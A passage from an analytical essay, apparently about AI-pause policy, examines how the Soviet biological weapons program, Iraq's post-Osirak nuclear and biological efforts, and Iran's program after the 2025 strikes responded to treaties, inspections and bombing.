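Zilinskas traces the expansion mainly to two men, Yuri Ovchinnikov and General Yefim Smirnov. Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, knew how far Soviet biology had fallen behind. According to colleagues, he cared little for weapons but saw them as the surest way to get money for molecular biology. He reportedly said, though the remark may be apocryphal, that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new medicines but would fully support a single weapon. Smirnov ran the existing program and had to defend it against officers who thought it useless. New genetic techniques gave him an answer to these critics, and a warning that the Americans would use the same techniques added urgency.

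Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision:

- The old program gave supporters of a new one an institutional base.
- A large civilian biotechnology industry could provide cover.
- Influential scientists lobbied for the new techniques.
- The military was in the habit of acquiring any new technology that appeared in the West.
- The General Staff thought that biological weapons could be decisive in a war with the United States or China.
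- The program had a good chance of staying secret.

Five of these six would have applied without any treaty. The sixth mattered more once a treaty was in prospect, but even then it was a reason to expect cheating to succeed, and the desire for the weapons had other causes.

The order of events also counts against the treaty as a cause, but not decisively. The Central Committee approved the expansion a few months before the Soviet Union signed the BWC, but Soviet diplomats had already agreed to negotiate, so the leaders probably knew that a ban was coming. Stronger evidence comes from Arkady Shevchenko, who was then an adviser to Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko and later defected. In a passage Leitenberg quotes in 1996, Shevchenko recalls that the military rejected any international control of biological weapons, while Gromyko wanted to respond to the British proposal for propaganda reasons.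 The military told Gromyko to go ahead and sign, since without controls, "who would know anyway?"

Moscow could have refused to sign the BWC and carried on legally. It signed because a treaty without inspections barely constrained it. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union was a permanent member and could veto an investigation. Under the hide-or-quit condition, both the chance of discovery and the penalty looked small, so the BWC hardly coerced the Soviet Union. The Soviet government wanted the weapons, helped write a ban that nobody could enforce, and then used the ban to disguise its program.

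The ban did have one effect that the underground argument predicts, greater secrecy. Zilinskas writes that the biological program was even more highly classified than the nuclear program because it was about to become illegal. Moscow gave up the chance to deter enemies by announcing that it had the weapons. American restraint may also have made cheating more attractive. Leitenberg's slides list as a possible motive the chance to gain a unilateral advantage once the American program had ended. Gan's model of an AI pause contains the same temptation, but in the Soviet case the rival had stopped on its own more than two years before anyone signed the treaty.

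### A false story about an American program

The United States may have given Soviet leaders another reason to expand their program. From about 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons research. After Nixon's announcement in November 1969, they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological program. According to Leitenberg's testimony, the National Security Council and the CIA learned of the operation only in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of the year.

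Ending it did not undo the damage. *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a post on a blog about nuclear secrecy, points out that Washington could hardly announce that some of the Soviet Union's intelligence was fabricated and expect Moscow to believe it.

*The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their 2012 book, considered the operation a "horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the American program had never stopped. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) quotes the book's suggestion that the deception may have led to a great expansion of the Soviet anthrax program.

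Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the operation had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the BWC. He based this on interviews with former Politburo staff, foreign ministry officials and senior managers of the weapons program. According to his slides, none of his informants had ever heard of the American messages, and no account of the scientists' 1971 proposal or the Central Committee's decision mentions them. The Central Committee papers that researchers obtained do not mention them either, but those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so the omission is weak evidence about a decision made 15 years earlier.

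The two positions are closer than they look, because a false report could have strengthened a belief or enlarged one part of the program without deciding whether the program went ahead. Soviet leaders already had reasons for suspicion. A secret decree of August 1967 reviewed the evidence of an extensive American program, which did exist at the time, and called for matching Soviet preparations. Zilinskas, writing in 2016, treats distrust of Nixon's announcement as important but does not include the deception among his six factors. Leitenberg's later conclusion is the better supported explanation of why the Soviet Union broke the treaty, although the people he interviewed may not have seen the intelligence that reached the General Staff.

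### No ban, or a ban with inspectors

Without the BWC, the Soviet Union would probably still have expanded its program. It had kept one for more than 40 years, the scientists would still have wanted money, and the United States had already given up its weapons. The program would probably have stayed secret too, as it had been when it was legal, though perhaps with fewer false stories for its staff. Evidence that the treaty made the program larger is hard to find.

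The treaty did give other governments some leverage. When the United States and Britain confronted Moscow in 1990, they could demand an end to the program because the Soviet Union had promised not to have one. Without that promise, the discovery might have provoked a new arms race. But the treaty also made other countries complacent. Leitenberg recalls that most of the arms control community thought biological warfare had disappeared, yet by the end of the 1980s at least half a dozen countries had decided to develop biological weapons.

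The Soviet Union would probably not have accepted a treaty with inspections in 1972. Leitenberg writes that it would not consider on-site verification before the mid-1980s, and Shevchenko's account of the military's attitude supports this. The realistic alternatives were therefore a ban without inspection or no ban. Inspections in the United States probably would not have reassured Moscow either. In August 1972, the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons facilities that were becoming cancer laboratories and complained afterwards that the visit was superficial.

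In November 1986, the Politburo discussed destroying its biological stockpiles because it expected a chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors into the country. According to the CISSM slides, the leaders gave the program 18 months to destroy its stocks and the lines that filled weapons. The military and Biopreparat won repeated extensions, into 1990, and advanced research continued. The expectation of inspectors thus brought about destruction that the BWC had not, but only of the most visible part of the program.

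NTI reports that in 1988 the Soviet military secretly buried large quantities of poorly sterilized anthrax on an island in the Aral Sea to hide it from possible foreign inspectors. An American-funded project dug it up and decontaminated it in 2002. The burial is better evidence than the 1971 expansion for the argument that suppression drives dangerous programs underground, because the threat of inspection led to more careless disposal. But the same threat also led the military to get rid of a stockpile it would otherwise have kept.

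From 1995 to 2001, the parties to the BWC tried to negotiate the inspections that the treaty lacked. The United States, which had destroyed its own biological weapons, rejected the draft. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), American officials argued that the protocol would verify little, would let violators claim to be in compliance, and would expose the secrets of biotechnology companies and biodefense laboratories. Coe and Vaynman's model predicts the last objection.

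### How outsiders found out

American intelligence knew very little about the program for most of its existence. In 1963, it asserted that the Soviet Union had an active research effort but identified no plant for mass production. In 1969, the CIA thought the Soviet military was skeptical of biological weapons. In the book that FAS summarizes, Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe American intelligence as "meager and often of dubious value" for the 1970s and only slightly better for the 1980s.

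Smithson explains that laboratories and fermentation plants for weapons look much like those for vaccines, which limits what satellites can reveal. PauseAI expects large GPU clusters, by contrast, to be hard to hide. Analysts did come to suspect several Soviet military sites, and a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk increased their suspicion. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times about the outbreak, and Soviet diplomats answered that the Americans were damaging the BWC and détente. American intelligence had identified only nine suspected weapons sites before defectors reported more, although 40 to 50 existed.

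Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 (in late October according to Leitenberg, in March according to Zilinskas). He revealed that a network of nominally civilian institutes belonged to the Soviet biological weapons program. By then the BWC had been in force for 14 years. Leitenberg concludes that the program's exposure was essentially the work of this one well-placed defector, and not the result of Gorbachev's other arms control agreements or the collapse of the Soviet Union.

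The United States and Britain made a joint formal diplomatic protest in 1990. Leitenberg dates it to mid-March in his testimony but to May 15 in his slides. Alibek helped write the Soviet denial and took it to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. Karpov said he knew who Alibek was and what he did, and told him that nothing in the denial was true. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials raised the matter as many as fifteen times. Politburo papers show that Gorbachev knew about the program, but he kept denying it.

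The two governments complained in private because they wanted to settle the issue quietly and avoid weakening Gorbachev, who was also dealing with German reunification, food shortages and independence movements. This restraint reduced the consequences of being caught. A government that needs a violator's help on other matters may be unwilling to punish a hidden program even after finding it.

Western experts first visited Soviet sites in 1991, and their hosts lied about what they were seeing. More visits followed in 1993 and 1994. A defector told British intelligence that every site open to inspection had a convincing cover story about vaccines, and that secret work went on in areas visitors never entered. British and American inspectors still noticed a "substantial infrastructure with no commercial purpose" and links to the Russian military. It was much harder for the hosts to explain why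 a civilian enterprise had so much unused capacity than to explain a laboratory.

### An admission without a full account

Boris Yeltsin admitted in January 1992 that there had been "a lag in implementing" the BWC. Leitenberg writes that the United States forced the admission. The prospect of aid contributed, because the US Senate had made money for destroying Russia's strategic weapons conditional on a commitment to comply with arms control agreements. In April, Yeltsin banned all work that broke the treaty.

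Russia found it harder to end the program than to admit to it. Yeltsin asked a former deputy head of the Soviet chemical forces to supervise the shutdown, and promised to dismiss the officials who had run the program but never did. Russia's 1992 declaration of its past activities left out Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Yeltsin later complained that his own deputies could not find out what was happening. The program's secrecy now kept the president as well as foreigners from seeing inside it, so even a government that wanted to comply might not have been able to end the program by decree. Leitenberg doubts that Yeltsin was ever serious about ending it.

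After further defections, the United States and Britain pressed Russia into a trilateral statement in September 1992. In it, Russia confirmed that it had ended offensive research and promised visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with access to military sites to follow. In return, Russian experts could visit sites in the United States and Britain.

Russia used this reciprocity to stall. After its inspectors visited the American drug company Pfizer, Radio Moscow reported that the company was producing biological weapons. Russian negotiators demanded that all rules and definitions be settled before anyone entered a military laboratory, and asked for access to US military medical laboratories overseas. The talks ended in 1996 without any visits to the Russian military's biological laboratories. Russia may have had legitimate secrets to protect, but it was a proven violator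 that still denied most of what it had done, so other governments had little reason to give it the benefit of the doubt.

### The sites that opened and the sites that stayed closed

Aid gave Western governments access that they could not get through the trilateral talks. By the early 1990s, many of Biopreparat's scientists were not being paid. Vector lost an estimated 3,500 employees between the late 1980s and 1994, and the institute at Obolensk, near Moscow, lost more than half its staff between 1990 and 1996. Western governments feared that these people would sell their skills to other countries, so they began to fund civilian research at the institutes.

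Money for former biological weapons scientists came slowly. The International Science and Technology Center, which several governments set up in Moscow in 1992 to employ former weapons scientists, at first concentrated on nuclear and missile experts. In 1996, only 4 percent of the projects it funded involved former biological weapons specialists, and in 1998 biologists made up about 15 percent. From 1997 to 2009, an American program for reducing threats from the former Soviet Union spent almost $800 million on biological projects there, with about $100 million going to Russia.

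In exchange, American scientists worked inside laboratories that had once been top secret. Some members of Congress objected that the grants could help Russia keep its weapons teams together. Supporters replied that Russia would study dangerous diseases in any case and joint projects let outsiders see what it was doing. Leitenberg judges that aid from the United States and the European Union gave assurance that the former Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites were doing legitimate work. He also finds that almost no weapons expertise spread to other countries. About a dozen people went to Iran, none of them from the four major Biopreparat institutes.

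Russia never opened the military laboratories to outsiders. Leitenberg counts three central ones and NTI counts four, including a military medicine institute in St. Petersburg. Senator Richard Lugar, who co-sponsored the American aid program, once travelled to the laboratory in Kirov after receiving signals that he could enter, but officials turned him away at the last minute. In 2013, the US State Department still could not establish whether Russia had completely destroyed the old program or converted it to peaceful purposes. Russia had announced in 2012 that it would not renew the aid program, and by then it officially maintained that the Soviet Union had never had an offensive program.

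Biopreparat had lost most of its money and needed new customers, while the military laboratories still had the Defense Ministry's support. The managers with the least to hide may also have been the quickest to accept visitors. The comparison is therefore not enough to conclude that aid works where pressure fails, but it suggests that people in a hidden project are easier to reach when they can earn a living by leaving it.

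### What interviews and partial archives cannot settle

Nobody outside the Russian government has seen the papers behind the 1971 decision. Zilinskas writes that all contemporary documents on the offensive program remain classified, and that the officers and officials who ran it have spoken only to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. According to CISSM, the 2012 book draws on interviews with Soviet scientists and managers, Central Committee papers, and declassified American and British documents. The Central Committee papers are most useful for Gorbachev's years, 15 years after the program's great expansion.

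The interviews are also limited, because most of the witnesses came from Biopreparat and did not have the clearance to learn how the leadership made decisions. Even the account of the memorandum in which Ovchinnikov is supposed to have made his case is third-hand, since Pasechnik never read it and relied on what friends told him. Defectors and former scientists may have reasons to exaggerate the program or play down their own part in it.

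Historians still disagree about whom the weapons were for. Many of the scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed believed that the target was China. Leitenberg points to both China and Europe, including the NATO forces there, because the program's aircraft could not reach any part of the continental United States except Alaska. Smithson, relying more on Alibek, describes plans to attack American cities. The intended target matters for explaining why the program existed, because a program aimed at China would have had little to do with whether the United States was complying with the BWC. It is also unclear when the program ended, or whether all of it did.

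The selection effect is strong in this case. Researchers know about the program in such detail because Pasechnik and Alibek defected and because the Soviet Union collapsed, which left thousands of other scientists in need of foreign money.

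## Bombed nuclear programs: Iraq after 1981 and Iran after 2025

Iraq's nuclear program faced much harsher coercion than the biological program Soviet leaders hid, which hardly anyone was trying to stop. Israel sabotaged Iraq's equipment, probably had some of its scientists killed, and bombed its main reactor in 1981. Iraq then began a secret effort to build a bomb. Fields (2025) gives the usual reading in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, that the strike pushed the program underground and made Saddam Hussein want nuclear weapons more. The sequence closely fits the argument that suppression drives programs underground, but how much it proves depends on what Iraq would have done if the reactor had survived.

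### The reactor and its inspectors

A state can get the explosive material for a nuclear bomb by making plutonium in a reactor or by enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 from its natural 0.7 percent to around 90 percent. In the mid-1970s, Iraq asked France for a reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. According to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), France instead supplied something less useful, a 70-megawatt research reactor and a smaller companion, which together became known as Osirak. Iraq had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, so the reactors came under IAEA safeguards.

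In September 1975, when he was vice president, Saddam publicly called the purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Between 1978 and 1981 he repeatedly told aides that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel, according to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, by the former State Department official Bennett Ramberg.

Osirak was a poor way to get nuclear weapons. A bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium, and Reiter collects widely varying estimates of how much the larger reactor could have made.

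| Origin of the estimate | Possible plutonium production |
|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | About 1 kg a year |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | About 2 kg a year |
| France | About 4 kg a year |
| Israel | About 8 kg a year |
| An IAEA official | Enough for one bomb every four years |
| US Congressional Research Service, 1981 | Enough for one bomb in 10 to 30 years |

The last two estimates assume that Iraq could have evaded every inspection, which would have been hard. French technicians worked at the site continuously and reported daily, under an agreement that ran until 1989. IAEA inspectors came every two to four weeks, and the agency would probably have installed cameras before the reactor started. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have required moving heavy, radioactive uranium rods about 1,200 times. It would also have required far more fuel than research did, and France, which supplied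 the fuel, could have stopped deliveries.

France had taken other precautions. Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021), which reprints an introduction by the US National Security Archive, reports that French officials told Washington about secret technical measures to make the reactor and its fuel harder to use for weapons. It is unclear whether they told Israel.

Some experts still doubted the inspections. After an Iranian air raid on the site in 1980, Iraq kept IAEA inspectors out for a few months on the pretext that the plant was unsafe. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. But Iraq and the agency had not yet settled the detailed inspection rules for the reactor, so the system Reiter trusts was only partly in place when Israel attacked.

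### A strike and a secret program

Before bombing the larger reactor, Israel asked France to cancel the sale and leaked alarming stories to the press. In April 1979, explosions damaged the reactor cores in a French warehouse. Someone, presumably Israel, also murdered three scientists working on the project. The project continued, and on June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor before it had begun to operate, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer.

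In August 1981, the State Department's intelligence branch judged that the raid had temporarily set back Iraq's nuclear research but might have increased its interest in a weapon, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear* (2021). The CIA's *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) called the damage a significant setback that had probably left Iraq's long-range ambitions unchanged.

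In September 1981, Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned for political reasons. According to Iraqi scientists' memoirs cited by Reiter, Saddam told Jafar that Iraq needed something to deter Israel and would now build a nuclear weapon in secret. Jafar, who later ran the program, persuaded him to stay in the NPT. IAEA inspectors could therefore confirm that Israel had wrecked the reactor, while the new work went on in places they did not inspect.

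*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011) draws on Iraqi sources that became available after the American invasion of 2003. It finds that the 1981 strike set off a covert weapons program where none had existed, but also forced Iraq to take a harder and slower route, uranium enrichment. The new program was grossly inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build nuclear weapons.

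Despite what Saddam was saying, Iraq had no weapons program before the 1981 strike, in the sense that Braut-Hegghammer means: it had ambitions but no separate staff or budget for building a bomb. Ramberg, drawing on the same article, describes a program in "drift", lacking political direction and any large facility that outsiders did not inspect. The arrest of Jafar and another senior scientist had made matters worse.

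The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, an October 2011 policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, argues that Iraq wanted the reactor for the knowledge it would need if it later acquired a better one outside safeguards. If that is right, Iraq was not close to making plutonium at Osirak, but any bomb it eventually built would have required a hidden plant. The strike may have brought forward a secret program that would otherwise have started years later, or never if Saddam had remained distracted. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence is strong on how the program changed after June 1981 and necessarily weaker on what would have happened in the late 1980s without the raid.

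### Where "7,000 scientists and $10 billion" comes from

Critics of the strike often cite figures on the Iraqi program's staff and spending to show how much it backfired. RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012) quotes the political scientist Colin Kahl, who quotes Reiter as saying that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Reiter's note gives two sources for the figures, a 2003 CNN interview with Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who had moved to the United States, and Jafar's memoir.

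Hamza is a disputed witness. Hussein Kamal, Saddam's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons industries, called him a professional liar. David Albright, a former weapons inspector who had written an article with Hamza, concluded that Hamza had begun to exaggerate his experiences. Others said he had done little weapons work. Richard Perle and James Woolsey, former senior American officials, defended him. Reiter reports this dispute in another note but repeats the figures in the main text without qualification. Later writers have usually copied the text without the notes.

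Jafar was better placed to know how large the program was, so the figures may be roughly right. They still do not measure the effect of the strike, because they are undated and much of the growth could have come in the late 1980s, after Iraq's war with Iran ended, or after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The sources more firmly support the conclusion that the program grew and became better organized after 1981.

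### Did the strike delay an Iraqi bomb?

Reiter argues that the Iraqi reactor Israel bombed in 1981 was a poor route to a bomb. It would have made little plutonium, inspectors would probably have noticed any attempt to use it for weapons, and France would then have cut off the fuel. France was also switching to a less enriched fuel, called Caramel, that was worse for making plutonium and useless as bomb material. It had sent Iraq 12 kg of uranium enriched to 93 percent in 1980, but soon after the strike it declared that any rebuilt reactor would receive only Caramel. Iraq replaced this slow, monitored route with one that outsiders were not watching.

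The fullest defense of the strike that Reiter discusses is a 2004 article by Jeremy Tamsett. Tamsett credits the raid with the fact that Iraq had no bomb when the Gulf War began in January 1991, arguing that it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved too difficult. The Los Angeles Times' *'81 Israeli Raid on Iraq Reactor Called Crucial* reports a similar view among Israeli specialists in 1990, who believed that without the strike, Iraq would by then have made enough plutonium at Osirak for nuclear weapons.

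Reiter replies that Tamsett assumes the reactor could have made 25 kg of plutonium a year, three times even the Israeli estimate. Iraq also made more progress with enrichment than Tamsett allows. By August 1990, it had one working centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, and planned to build 1,000 in secret. Jafar expected them to be ready by 1993 or 1994. Albright estimated that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995. Plutonium from Osirak would not have been enough by itself, because in 1991 Iraq's scientists still had not solved several bomb design problems that they would have faced with either plutonium or uranium. Richard Betts, in *The Osirak Fallacy* (2006), agrees that Iraq did not need the reactor and could not have built a bomb with it alone, but thinks Iraq was very close to a weapon nine years after the raid. That seems to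 overstate Iraq's progress, given the unfinished centrifuges.

A better case for the strike depends less on the reactor than on the delay the strike caused. In *The Begin Doctrine* (2018), published by the Israeli security institute INSS, Amos Yadlin concedes that bombing a reactor can delay a determined state by only a few years and may speed up its efforts. But other things can happen during those years. Iraq spent most of the 1980s fighting Iran, then invaded Kuwait, lost a war and had to admit inspectors. The former White House official Kenneth Pollack similarly argues that a delay just long enough to reach the Gulf War proved permanent. Yadlin was one of the pilots in the raid and is hardly neutral, but the reasoning is sound, because a delay can help even if the attacker doesn't know in advance what will happen during it.

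The argument still holds only if the strike delayed Iraq's program. If Braut-Hegghammer is right that Iraq had no real weapons program in 1981, the raid may have prompted Iraq to start one. Saddam's invasion of Kuwait would then have led to the end of a danger that the raid had helped to create.

Reiter's account also has a weakness in assuming that, if Iraq had found the reactor too closely watched, it would have made no other attempt for some years. Hamza said in 2000 that Iraq decided to build a small secret reactor because of IAEA restrictions. He implied that plans existed by 1981, while Iraqi officials told UN inspectors that the project began in 1985, after France had declined to rebuild Osirak. The project never got beyond theoretical studies. Reiter grants that successful inspections might have driven Iraq to work in secret, but replies that the strike did so anyway, probably sooner.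 So inspection may also drive a program underground, but at Osirak it would at least have left French technicians and IAEA officials in contact with Iraq's scientists.

Inspected material was not entirely safe either. After invading Kuwait, Iraq began a crash program to build a bomb from the French uranium, which was still under IAEA supervision, but ran out of time. Safeguards can detect a state taking declared material but cannot physically prevent it.

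### Biological weapons and the war with Iran

According to Smithson, Iraq responded to the destruction of its reactor not only with a secret nuclear program but also by turning to biological weapons as a strategic alternative. Its early work on such weapons had been faltering by the late 1970s. If this is correct, Israel's strike encouraged Iraq to pursue another kind of weapon that is easier to conceal, an effect that the underground argument rarely considers.

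The evidence for this link is thin. Smithson cites the National Security Archive's collection of documents on the strike, but the collection's introduction, as Shafaq News reprints it, discusses only the nuclear program. Reiter mentions the idea as other people's speculation. Iraqi leaders believed that Israel had biological weapons and wanted something to deter it, but they had believed this before the raid.

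The timing of Iraq's biological program fits the war with Iran better than the Israeli strike. The war began in September 1980, nine months before the strike, and Smithson herself writes that Saddam regarded Iran as his main enemy. Iraq started using chemical weapons against Iranian offensives in August 1983 and restarted its biological program the same year. Smithson says the perceived success of chemical weapons helped revive the program. A professor's proposal in the early 1980s also helped, much as Ovchinnikov's lobbying had in Moscow. Iraq would probably have developed biological weapons without the Israeli strike, though the loss of the reactor seems to have made the idea more attractive.

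The Iran-Iraq War gave Saddam another reason to want a bomb, but it also used up money and kept European engineers from returning to repair Osirak. So neither the secret program's growth nor its slow progress can be attributed to Israel's bombing alone.

Smithson estimates that about 500 people worked on Iraq's biological weapons, less than 1 percent of the number in the Soviet program. A handful of officials made the main decisions, with Kamal in charge. In 1988, Iraq quickly built a dedicated production plant, Al Hakam, in the desert south of Baghdad. In late 1990, with war approaching, Kamal ordered officials to arm weapons quickly. By mid-January, Iraq had filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, but it never used them.

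### Bombs missed what inspectors found

In January 1991, a coalition led by the United States attacked Iraq to drive it out of Kuwait. The coalition's bombers gave priority to Iraq's unconventional weapons, so their targets show what outsiders knew about them. The coalition had correctly identified two of the biological sites, Salman Pak and Al Taji. It had not identified the production site at Al Hakam and did not bomb it. Another production site, a civilian vaccine plant at Al Daura, also survived. The bombers destroyed a baby milk factory that had nothing to do with the program and 19 storage bunkers, none of which held the biological weapons.

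The coalition had the same problem with nuclear targets. Israel had bombed a reactor in plain sight in 1981. Ten years later the coalition had a much larger air force, but Ramberg writes that it bombed with incomplete knowledge of Iraq's secret enrichment work and missed significant parts of it.

Under the ceasefire, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its long-range missiles, and kept sanctions in place until it did. The IAEA inspected the nuclear program, and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), inspected the rest. UNSCOM's inspectors could visit undeclared sites, and the United States gave them satellite and U-2 spy plane images.

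Iraq first responded to the threat of inspection by becoming even more secretive, which supports the argument that suppression drives programs underground. Before UNSCOM's inspectors arrived, Iraq secretly destroyed its biological weapons on Saddam's orders but kept the means of making new ones. It passed off Al Hakam as a factory for pesticide and animal feed, and Kamal directed a large effort to conceal documents and equipment. In the late summer of 1991, the government made scientists sign a paper accepting that they would be executed if they revealed how far the program had gone.

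But the secrecy did not last. Some UNSCOM inspectors saw from their first visit that the Iraqis were not telling the truth, and they kept coming back with more questions. Photographs alone had misled American analysts, some of whom at first objected when inspectors contradicted them. The analysts improved once they began studying the pictures with the inspectors. In July 1995, the inspectors forced Iraq to admit that it had produced biological agents. Kamal's defection to Jordan in August helped bring about a fuller admission, that Iraq had also filled weapons with the agents. UNSCOM destroyed Al Hakam in 1996.

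Exposing Biopreparat had taken a defector. In Iraq, within about five years, inspectors had uncovered a program that started in secret and had destroyed its main plant. They had advantages that no one had in Moscow, since Iraq had just lost a war, had no veto in the Security Council and was under sanctions that only cooperation could lift. The chance of discovery was also high. Few governments that hide a dangerous project will be in such a weak position.

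Sanctions slowed Iraq down but also made it less dependent on foreign sellers, whose records had been a source of evidence. Iraq could not buy large fermenters abroad, so it took equipment for Al Hakam from a vaccine plant and another civilian factory. When it had trouble importing supplies for growing bacteria in 1990, it learned to make them itself.

Iraq suffered greatly for having destroyed its weapons without witnesses. UN inspectors left in December 1998, before American and British air strikes, and for nearly four years nobody could check what Iraq was doing. In 2002, American intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq's biological program was active and larger than before 1991. They also described mobile laboratories, a claim that rested on a single defector. After the invasion of 2003, investigators found no active program. Intelligence agencies that had missed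 real factories before 1991 had now reported ones that did not exist, with no inspectors to correct them.

### New powers for the IAEA

The discovery of Iraq's secret enrichment work embarrassed the IAEA, whose inspectors had visited Tuwaitha throughout the 1980s. The inspectors had done roughly what member states asked of them. Safeguards then were meant to account for the nuclear material a state had declared. Inspectors had little means of looking for anything else, so a state could pass inspection at one building while enriching uranium in the next.

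During the 1990s, the agency began taking environmental samples, which can reveal traces of nuclear work, and making more use of satellite images and intelligence from governments. In 1997, its board approved the Model Additional Protocol. States that accept it must report much more about their nuclear industries, including research and manufacturing that involve no nuclear material, and must let inspectors visit places beyond the declared sites at short notice.

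Iraq's secret program therefore made later secret programs harder to run, an effect that a count of hidden projects would miss. But the improvement came only after a war had revealed the failure, and the protocol is voluntary. A government that wants to hide something can decline to sign the protocol, or sign it and later stop applying it, as Iran did.

### Iran hid sites before anyone bombed them

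In August 2002, an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed that the government was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. In September 2009, the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building another inside a mountain at Fordow, near the city of Qom. Iran had told the IAEA about it only days earlier. The agency later concluded that Iran had also carried out a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003. Iran concealed this work before anyone had bombed its enrichment plants, so the strikes of 2025 cannot explain the concealment.

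Earlier attacks may help explain why Iran hid its plants. Iraq and Iran bombed each other's nuclear sites during their war in the 1980s, and Reiter writes that Iran, North Korea and Iraq itself learned from Osirak to disperse and conceal their facilities. Yadlin also observes that Israel's enemies learned from its raids, and that centrifuge plants are easier to scatter and protect than reactors. If so, a strike on one country can encourage secrecy in another. But Iran was also under American sanctions and had a weapons effort to protect, and it is unclear from the sources how much each of these reasons mattered.

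Exposure made these projects more open. After 2002, Iran let inspectors into Natanz and for a time applied the Additional Protocol. Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, it accepted limits on enrichment and much closer monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021 and removed many of the IAEA's cameras in 2022, after which the agency could no longer say how many centrifuges Iran had made.

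The inspectors had therefore lost some of their information about Iran's program well before the bombing, because of a dispute over sanctions. But they still went to Iran's declared enrichment plants almost every day and measured the uranium there. Other governments knew how much uranium Iran had enriched, to what level, and roughly where it was.

### What the inspectors lost in June 2025

On June 13, 2025, Israel began a 12-day air campaign against Iran. The United States joined on June 22 and bombed Fordow, Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors left the country. They later returned to some undamaged sites, including the power reactor at Bushehr, but not to the bombed enrichment plants.

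The most important gap concerns uranium that Iran had already enriched. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent when the attacks began. That level is a short technical step from weapons grade, and by the agency's yardstick the stockpile would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. More than a year later, the agency had not verified any of it and had no continuity of knowledge about it. The uranium could be where inspectors last saw it, under rubble, or at a site they don't know about.

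The agency also cannot account for a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran announced the plant the day before the Israeli attack, after the IAEA's board had formally found the country in breach of its safeguards obligations. Inspectors had been about to visit but have never seen the plant, so nobody outside Iran can tell whether it is a working facility or an empty hall. It is not quite a hidden project under the definitions used here, because Iran declared that it exists.

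American and Israeli attacks on Iran began a larger war in February 2026, before inspectors had regained access to the bombed sites. Further bombing could destroy more equipment, but it also made it harder to reconstruct the missing record of equipment and material, which may have been moved, burned or buried under collapsed buildings more than once.

### Lost monitoring is not a secret bomb

None of this shows that Iran is building a nuclear weapon in secret. Before the strikes, Rafael Grossi, the director general of the IAEA, said the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to make one, and American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had not decided to do so. The agency knew less after the strikes, but that is not evidence of a weapons program. Iran may keep inspectors away because it is moving uranium to a secret plant. It may also fear that their reports would help Israel and the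 United States choose targets, the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, or it may want to keep its one remaining bargaining chip.

Iraq's history supports caution both in ruling out a secret weapons program and in assuming that one exists. In the 1980s, inspectors saw nothing wrong while Iraq enriched uranium. After 1998, the absence of inspectors helped persuade governments that Iraq had weapons it had already destroyed. People will expect a secret Iranian bomb program if they take Osirak as the precedent, or a false alarm if they think of 2003.

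The physical damage to Iran's program counts in favor of the bombing, but its extent is uncertain, partly because officials had political reasons to exaggerate or minimize it. SpyTalk's *New in SpyWeek* reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency, in a classified assessment written a day after the American raid, concluded that the bombs had not destroyed the core of the program and had probably set it back by only months. The director of the CIA soon cited new intelligence that the sites were "severely damaged", and the director of national intelligence said they were destroyed. The first assessment was hasty, and the later statements came as President Trump was insisting that the raid had obliterated the sites. Grossi called the damage severe but not total and thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

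Even if the lowest of these estimates is right, Iran suffered a real loss. It had spent more than 20 years building its enrichment plants, and Israel had also killed many of Iran's senior nuclear scientists. Anyone trying to finish a bomb in a hidden workshop would have fewer machines and colleagues than before, and would have to worry about spies, who had evidently given Israel a great deal of information.

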